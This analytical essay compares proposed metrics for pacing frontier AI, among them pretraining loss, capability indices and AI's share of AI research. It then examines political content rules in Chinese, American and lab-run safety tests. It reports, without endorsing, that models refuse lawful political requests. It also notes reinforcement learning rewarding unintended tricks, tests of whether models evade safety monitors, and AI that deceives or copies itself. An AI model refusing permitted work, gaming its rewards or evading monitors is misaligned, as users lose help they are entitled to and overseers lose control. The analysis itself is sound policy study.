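As training becomes more efficient, labs can build stronger models under the same limit on training compute, so anyone who wants AI companies to slow down needs something else to measure. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading labs to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models (CP24, *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race*, 2026). He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. But the call left open how to measure the pace, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out.

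OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number as the yardstick on 22 November. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that this number would not be enough.

### What the loss measures

Pachocki's number is the pretraining loss, the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text. Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. The perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 3.2. The last token contributes half of the total. A better model that gave that token a probability of 0.2, and the others the same probabilities as before, would have a loss of 0.98.

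Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression. A program can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text better can also compress it into a smaller file. Pachocki (2026) bases his case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on this equivalence. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a better compressor on a huge amount of data.

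The loss also depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. If one model cuts a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss is 900. A second model that gives the whole file the same probability but cuts it into 900 tokens has an average loss of 1.00. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

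### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal source code. Pachocki published values going back to GPT-3.5 and described what OpenAI's models could do at each level, which KIberblick summarised:

| Loss | Model | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
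| below 0.8 | current models | large advances in hacking and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | a forecast | further abilities that would transform the field |

The loss fell by 23 percent from the first value to 0.76. If OpenAI counted tokens the same way throughout, a compressed copy of its code would also be 23 percent smaller.

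Internal code makes a good held-out test because nobody outside the company can have put it in a training set. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI researchers calling it their best held-out test and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). OpenAI was therefore judging its models by their loss on internal code well before Pachocki proposed this measure as a basis for limits.

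Pachocki argues that benchmarks for particular tasks soon stop being useful, while the loss has remained the same yardstick for years and has been a reliable sign of new abilities. He wants labs to agree on "common limits", based on the loss and other measurements. No lab would train a model past a limit until developers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a milestone set in advance. One example he gives of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Once the labs had reached the milestone, the next limit would apply.

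Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because of what happened in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that he thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

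He admits that the loss does not show which tasks a model can do, and that he does not know which abilities to expect at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody may be testing for them today. Du (2024) had made a similar point about smaller models, writing that one cannot predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with a higher loss. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful about lower losses, but it would also leave labs with little basis for choosing one value over another.

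It is also unknown how low the loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor must be above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor were 0.40, the same fall would remove a sixth. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss on OpenAI's curve, although almost three years separated them. The loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

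The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was partly an artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models were trained more on code, so they might have improved more at code than at everything else. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, though he acknowledged that OpenAI had little held-out text to measure on. He also mentioned a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new method produces fewer, longer tokens, later models would look worse than they are without a correction, which could explain some of the flat stretch.

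### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan called the disclosure a valuable contribution and responded with Anthropic's own curve, which runs from Claude 1 to models the company uses only internally. Each lab calculates the loss with its own code and data, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. A Claude model and a GPT model that both have a loss of 0.8 may differ greatly in capability.

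Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool, for instance to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it misses reinforcement learning. For evidence he used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give his figures. The last column adds the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

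| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | " | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | " | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicted text better, but it scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually guarantees some minimum ability, but that a high loss does not rule out a much more capable model. GPT-4.5 fits the first claim, since it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which had a higher loss and little training in reasoning.

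There is reason for some suspicion of an index that Anthropic calculates itself. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raised the possibility that the company optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own models' scores. A comparison with Epoch's index shows no sign of this. Anthropic's version scores Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet slightly lower than Epoch's does, and o3 slightly higher. The gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is 12 points on Anthropic's version and about 10 on Epoch's, where the margins of error still do not overlap. However, the comparison covers only older models, so it does not show how the two versions differ on the newest ones.

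The public index also supports Kaplan over a longer period. GPT-5.2 scored 26 points higher than GPT-4 (152.0 compared with 125.8), while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Pachocki had conceded this point before Kaplan made it. He wrote that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, and he wanted limits to use other measurements as well. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws were based on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

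The second objection is that a lab can easily shift the measured loss by changing the mix of training material or the evaluation format. Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to report a high one. The researcher Vladimir Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears, but it can still be arbitrarily capable.

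A lab could also use a less extreme trick, altering a model so that every correct token received 90 percent of its former probability and the rest was spread thinly over nonsense. The model's loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model at 0.76 would then score about 0.87, slightly better than GPT-4.5, although its first choice of token would almost always be the same as before. An auditor with access to the model could catch this. Moving some of the lab's code from pretraining to a later stage would be much harder to object to, because a developer could have ordinary technical reasons for it.

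Kaplan's third objection is that labs that honestly obeyed a limit could pretrain smaller models and spend more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can also reward tricks that the developer never intended. According to oaoage, Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial and that no reliable science of alignment exists yet.

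Faisal's headline that OpenAI's speed limit "won't work" overstates the disagreement. Kaplan wrote that a complete system of limits would have to mitigate the three drawbacks. He supports sharing loss figures and also wants a score for finished models (such as the Epoch index), tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would check the numbers for models that outsiders cannot use.

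### How much would a cap slow progress?

The dispute depends partly on a quantity that researchers can estimate, namely how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the formula

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date,

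in which c is the yearly gain for models whose pretrained versions predict text equally well. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, and c came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

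If the same held at the leading labs, a cap on the loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. A gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months, with an interval of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov says this doesn't make the cap a bad idea, since it would still slow progress, perhaps even by the right amount.

Ivanov calculated the loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for how each model splits text into tokens. The choice of text made little difference to the result. This suggests that measuring on code is less of a problem than Ord feared, although Ivanov could not repeat OpenAI's own measurement. An auditor could use the same method to compare labs, by running every pretrained model on the same fresh text and correcting for tokens, but the labs would have to give the auditor access.

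Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate applies to closed models, especially under an actual cap. The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Developers of open models can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which helps them at any given loss but helps the leading lab much less.

He describes halving as the most a cap could achieve. The effect could be smaller, because labs under a cap would move people and chips to the later stages of training, as Kaplan expects. It could also be larger if the gains from a fixed pretrained model eventually run out. OpenAI's history gives an example of the smaller effect. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 18 points higher on Epoch's index when it came out 11 months later. That is faster than the overall frontier trend of 16.6 points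 a year, so a cap at 0.90 would have slowed nothing in that period. But OpenAI introduced reasoning models in those months, and a lab can make that change only once.

Staff at METR were fairly positive about the proposal. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A more efficient training method can let a lab train a stronger model without exceeding a limit on compute, but it doesn't get around a limit on perplexity, because it lowers perplexity too.

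Mowshowitz similarly thought the number missed "at least half the picture" and would be hard to compare between labs, but he wanted every leading lab to publish it. He argued that the trend across each company's own models would be informative enough at first. He also complained that Anthropic said it preferred tests of capability but had not named a specific one. Kaplan named the Epoch index four days later.

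### Measuring AI's part in AI research

Anthropic had proposed its own metrics in September, days after Amodei's call. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, but no measure of capability.

The three measures address the danger that AI systems might build their own successors faster than people can follow. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents increasingly pass work on to dozens of other agents, and that at some point AI might stop collaborating with researchers and begin to lead, for instance by deciding the direction of the research. Anthropic included computing power because it is among the easiest inputs to verify.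 A low pretraining loss could make it possible for AI to lead research, but it does not show whether AI has begun to do so.

They cannot learn this from public tests either, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so somebody has to collect the evidence inside the companies. The results depend heavily on definitions. The same 90 percent share of AI-written code can mean that a team's engineers write 10 lines a day where they used to write 100, or that they still write 100 while AI adds another 900.

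Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have warned against reading too much into such shares. According to a guess in one post on its blog, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. In another discussion there, a commenter called the fraction of work done by AI a nearly useless measure, because a company with AI chooses different work to do.

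Turning a productivity gain into a gain in overall progress is harder still. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling the speed of progress this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean a gain of roughly 40 times, but guessed that about 5 times would be enough if staff were really working that much faster. Neither figure comes from an experiment. A company reporting enormous productivity gains could still be far from any limit on the speed of research if the higher figure is right, but might already be close if the lower one is.

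Amodei has suggested a rule that avoids some of this arithmetic. According to Faisal, if a new internal model advanced the frontier, the lab would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Somebody would still need a measure of capability to decide which models advance the frontier.

### Whose position each metric would favour

A limit affects the lab that reaches it first, and different labs would reach different limits first:

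| A limit on | Would first restrict | Could help |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | the lab with the best pretrained models | labs that gain more from reinforcement learning |
| A capability index | the lab with the best finished models | labs just behind it |
| AI's share of AI research | the lab that relies most on AI | labs that still rely more on people |
| Computing power for research | the lab that uses the most | labs with more efficient methods |

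Whether OpenAI would gain from the loss limit it proposed depends on where the labs set the limit and on who is ahead in pretraining. Outsiders can't determine who is ahead because the two companies' figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, so it might want to protect a lead, and a limit near its current level would let rivals catch up but not overtake it. But a leader would also reach the limit first and have to wait while the others caught up.

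The same suspicion could apply to Anthropic. Most of this year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, so limits on computing power might constrain Anthropic less than its rivals. A capability index would not restrict how Anthropic pretrains its models, and Anthropic would control how the internal version is calculated. But the index would also count everything the company gains from reinforcement learning, which a loss limit would not. If Anthropic had the strongest finished model, it would be asking for a limit that restricted Anthropic first.

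Self-interest would also lead companies to recommend measures they already use, because they understand them and know how to improve them. Both companies did this. Pachocki chose a number that OpenAI's researchers had long relied on and that only OpenAI can calculate on its code. Kaplan chose an index that Anthropic already calculated for itself, and the company was collecting its September measures before it proposed them to others. But researchers who weren't seeking an advantage would probably do the same, so this is weak evidence of motive.

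Both companies also put themselves at some disadvantage. Pachocki said that publishing OpenAI's values gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Anthropic published similar information in December, although only weeks earlier it had removed much of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to publish its loss figures in the meantime, and Kaplan said he was responding in kind to OpenAI. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay set the company back, or whether pretraining would otherwise have started on time. Either company may also have expected that being open first would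 give it influence over future rules.

These actions could reflect sincere concern, commercial calculation or both, and outsiders cannot tell which without internal messages like those that exposed the World Bank's changes. The timing of specific limits would be better evidence of motive. In January the US government set its chip export limit just above products it had already decided to allow. A lab would be doing much the same if it proposed a limit just beyond a model it had already trained. It would be taking a real risk if it committed to a number before knowing whether its next model would exceed it.

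## How governments build political aims into safety tests

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants labs to stop at common limits until they can show adequate safeguards, which would require safety tests that everyone accepts. Governments already test models for safety, but they disagree about what a safe model is. China considers a chatbot unsafe if it harms the country's image. American officials fault Chinese models for repeating the Chinese government's positions, and they want the models that federal agencies buy to be free of "ideological dogmas".

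### China's list of 31 risks

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It is in the title of China's main rulebook for chatbots, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It closely follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.

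The standard supports a legal duty. Since August 2023, companies whose AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

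| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
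| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

Companies test their models with three banks of questions, which they can write themselves. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must contain none of those risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

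The refusal test makes the political rules hard to evade. Three of the risks directly concern the state: subverting its power, endangering national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. If a company includes only the minimum number of questions on these risks, those questions make up 150 of the 2,000 in the first bank. A model could give a forbidden answer to all 150 and still pass with 92.5 percent. The refusal bank requires at least 20 questions per risk, so the same three risks make up at least 60 of its 500 questions. A model that answered those 60 could refuse at most 88 percent of the bank and would fail.

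A company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The third question bank must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", and a model that refuses too many of them fails. Its answers also must not harm the national image, so the easiest way to pass is to answer these questions favourably.

The Standardization Administration of China also suggests using the test questions to improve the model and then retesting it. This makes the score less informative, but a regulator who mainly wants to change how models behave may be happy for companies to train on the test. The regulator also does its own checks, and Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes a report that the audit teams focused on getting high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions.

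According to the standard's introduction, generative AI has brought many new risks, and the country urgently needs minimum safety requirements. The standard's list of risks puts helping people to undermine the state in the same group as promoting terrorism, because the government sees both as threats to public order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. According to a comment published with the translation, "safety" in the draft covers both people's physical safety and censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

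### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each in most cases. Most of the questions dealt with protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government has censored online, and 30 were less sensitive. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

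The gap was much smaller for less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone cannot explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That suggests the rules made a difference, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect. All nine models date from 2023 to early 2025.

A study of newer models isolates the political element better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. The requests came in sets of three that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. One was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The models refused the following shares of the English versions:

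| Developers | Set in China (%) | Set in a foreign democracy (%) | Set in an invented place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and recommended official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise the same.

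The Chinese models also often refused requests involving organised activity, even in support of the government, rejecting 54 percent of requests to mobilise its supporters compared with 24 percent of requests to express support for it. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media had the same priority, tolerating much criticism but removing posts that could bring people together. The models went further, refusing 42 percent of requests that only criticised a government. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four nearly always correctly labelled this criticism as not organising anyone. The refusals may occur because a company risks more from a forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal, even though the standard limits both.

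Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were stricter about harmful political requests than about equally harmful requests on other subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, which may be because their filters treat the subject as dangerous for other reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged sensitive Chinese topics more than any other category, most often for "violence". Models from outside China refuse other political requests too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political content that had hardly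 any harmful intent. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in two Russian models when users asked in Russian about political figures, though it notes that a model sometimes declines because it has never heard of the person.

Governments can also influence models without a safety test. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. State media make up part of the Chinese text that models learn from. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* reports similar patterns in 37 countries. Some apparent censorship in a model's answers may therefore come from its training text rather than its developer's efforts to pass the test.

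### The American order against "woke AI"

The US government's rules on political content apply to the AI it buys. President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but must not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Its main target is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for policies meant to help disadvantaged groups. It gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

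Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them. A vendor that violates these principles and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

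The order names only one ideology, DEI, as an example of what neutral models must avoid. In December, OMB, the White House budget office that sets rules for federal purchasing, followed with guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats the sentence but leaves out the words "such as DEI". This makes the guidance more neutral than the order it implements, but the order still applies, and a company worried about its contracts will know which kind of bias the government cares about most. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, warned that the order would promote censorship because companies have to satisfy an agency's own definition of truth and neutrality.

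OMB requires much less testing than China does, and it sets no question bank or pass mark. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and the guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example. Agencies may ask what a vendor changed to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government. This would cover the Chinese standard, the EU's AI Act and, read literally, California's laws. Agencies had to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

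Merve Hickok, who heads an organisation that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that these requirements are too weak. She objects that vendors grade themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, although most large AI companies already had contracts. Her main example is Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' arguments. Her organisation and others had complained to OMB that the model was neither objective nor neutral, but as of March 2026 the government was expanding its use of Grok. This suggests that officials apply the neutrality rule selectively, though the government may have run tests that it did not publish.

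### New names and a revised framework

Trump's AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order, has a chapter on protecting "free speech and American values". It includes an instruction to the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to decide which AI risks to look for. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised, but the online version still includes guidance to prioritise DEI in the teams that measure AI risks.

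If the word is removed, companies that follow the voluntary guide could still measure the risk but would have less reason to, and a risk that nobody measures rarely affects decisions. The two governments are moving in opposite directions on this point, since China's list of 31 risks includes "false and harmful information."

Britain and the United States also renamed their government AI testing institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations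 have been used under the guise of national security". The US Action Plan also required CAISI to study a political subject, how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions, even though both governments presented the changes as taking politics out of testing.

### CAISI's score for agreement with the Communist Party

CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model agrees with when answering a set of politically sensitive questions. In its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI found that the company's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models it tested.

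In November, CAISI applied an expanded version of the test to Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI therefore called the same model "highly censored" or "relatively uncensored" depending on the language. It warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in its earlier DeepSeek report because it had added questions.

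CAISI treats the score as a measure of censorship, but agreeing with the party and refusing to talk are different things. Suppose someone asks a model what happened to the protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and the question is on a Chinese company's list of those to refuse. The tests would probably mark the possible answers like this:

| The model's answer | China's refusal test | China's content test | CAISI's score |
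|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses | pass | pass | no agreement |
| It gives the party's account | fail | pass | agreement |
| It describes the killings | fail | fail | no agreement |

If CAISI counts only talking points, as its short definition suggests, a model that refuses gets the same score as one that answers frankly. Pan and Xu avoid this by counting refusals and wrong answers separately. Liu and colleagues found that 23 percent of the Chinese models' answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English, so counting refusals alone would also miss much of the censorship.

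CAISI was open about what it was looking for, and independent researchers have confirmed its main finding that Chinese models are restricted on these subjects. The test is still one-sided. It can show that a Chinese model favours Beijing, but it can't show whether an American model favours Washington, because CAISI has no matching list of the American government's positions.

### OpenAI and Anthropic define neutrality

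Two American labs published their own political bias tests in the months between the July order and OMB's guidance. The timing is only weak evidence that they had federal customers in mind, since OpenAI's rules for its models already included objectivity before the order.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model then grades each answer for five faults: expressing a political opinion of its own, covering only one side, reinforcing the user's heated language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotionally charged ones produced more, so a test with only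 neutral questions would have made all the models look better. Strongly liberal wording had a larger effect than strongly conservative wording.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in normal use showed signs of political bias. That figure depends mostly on how rarely people discuss politics with ChatGPT. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 percent of the political answers could be biased, and if one in a thousand were, up to 10 percent could be.

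Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tests whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks for an argument in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for the Republicans'. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66.

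Anthropic published a test on which its own models did not get the top score, which counts against the suspicion that it designed the test to favor them. It also released the prompts and had GPT-5 grade the same answers, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92 percent of them. Two human graders agreed with each other in 85 percent of cases. The two models may agree partly because they learned from similar text, so their agreement doesn't prove that they grade balance correctly. Anthropic has since included the test in its reports on new models, starting with Claude Opus 4.5.

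The result depends heavily on what counts as neutral. Anthropic also measured how often a model mentioned opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, although their even-handedness scores were only one point apart. Grok's high score for even-handedness doesn't resolve Hickok's complaint, because a model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still make false claims about the Holocaust.

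Both labs mainly used subjects from American politics. A model that is balanced between the two American parties may look far from neutral in a country where the main parties agree on public health care or gun control. Balance can also conflict with accuracy. If one prompt in a pair asks for evidence that human activity causes most global warming and the other asks for evidence that it does not, an accurate model should give a stronger answer to the first. A test that rewarded equally strong answers would penalise the model for this. The US order calls for both truth-seeking and neutrality but includes no guidance for vendors on what to do when they conflict.

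### A safety score that censorship can raise

A test of resistance to propaganda shows the effect of the choice of prompts. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) took claims from media and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, left out those that fact-checks had found to be true, and asked 17 models to write social media posts spreading the rest. A model's "integrity" score is the share of its answers that did not repeat the claim at full strength or make it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3 percent for Ministral 14B, a small French model, to 91.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

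A model can earn a high score by recognising propaganda or by avoiding politics altogether. To distinguish the two, Quelle and colleagues also asked the models to write posts about harmless political claims, and many of the higher-scoring models refused those too. They then tested factually grounded claims that were critical of China. All the Chinese models except Z.ai's GLM-5.2 complied with these requests 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with requests about comparable harmless claims. The filtering that a Chinese company might add to satisfy its regulator can therefore raise its model's score in a Western safety test.

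The benchmark includes only three countries, all authoritarian. The researchers chose them because their influence campaigns against democracies are well documented, which is a reasonable basis. But the scores don't show whether the same models would help with a campaign by the United States or one of its allies.

### Can rival governments agree on any harms?

Some critics conclude that every safety test reflects somebody's values. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) argues that countries that import American tests also import American blind spots. Western fairness tests, for instance, often miss caste prejudice in India. She wants countries to have "evaluation sovereignty", meaning institutions that can design and check tests for their own languages, laws and risks.

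Her example shows a gap, and adding questions about caste would fill it without making the test less accurate for anyone else. But the same principle would justify China's refusal bank, which reflects Chinese law and the risks that Chinese officials see. Local control makes a test more relevant to local conditions only if the people in control want to find the harms that local people face.

The opposing argument is that governments can agree on some harms whatever their politics. In 2024, TC260 told Chinese companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The British institute's new remit and CAISI's cover much the same weapons and attacks. An American and a Chinese official would probably also agree on whether a model had given working instructions for a nerve agent, but they would not agree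 on whether an answer about Taiwan was accurate.

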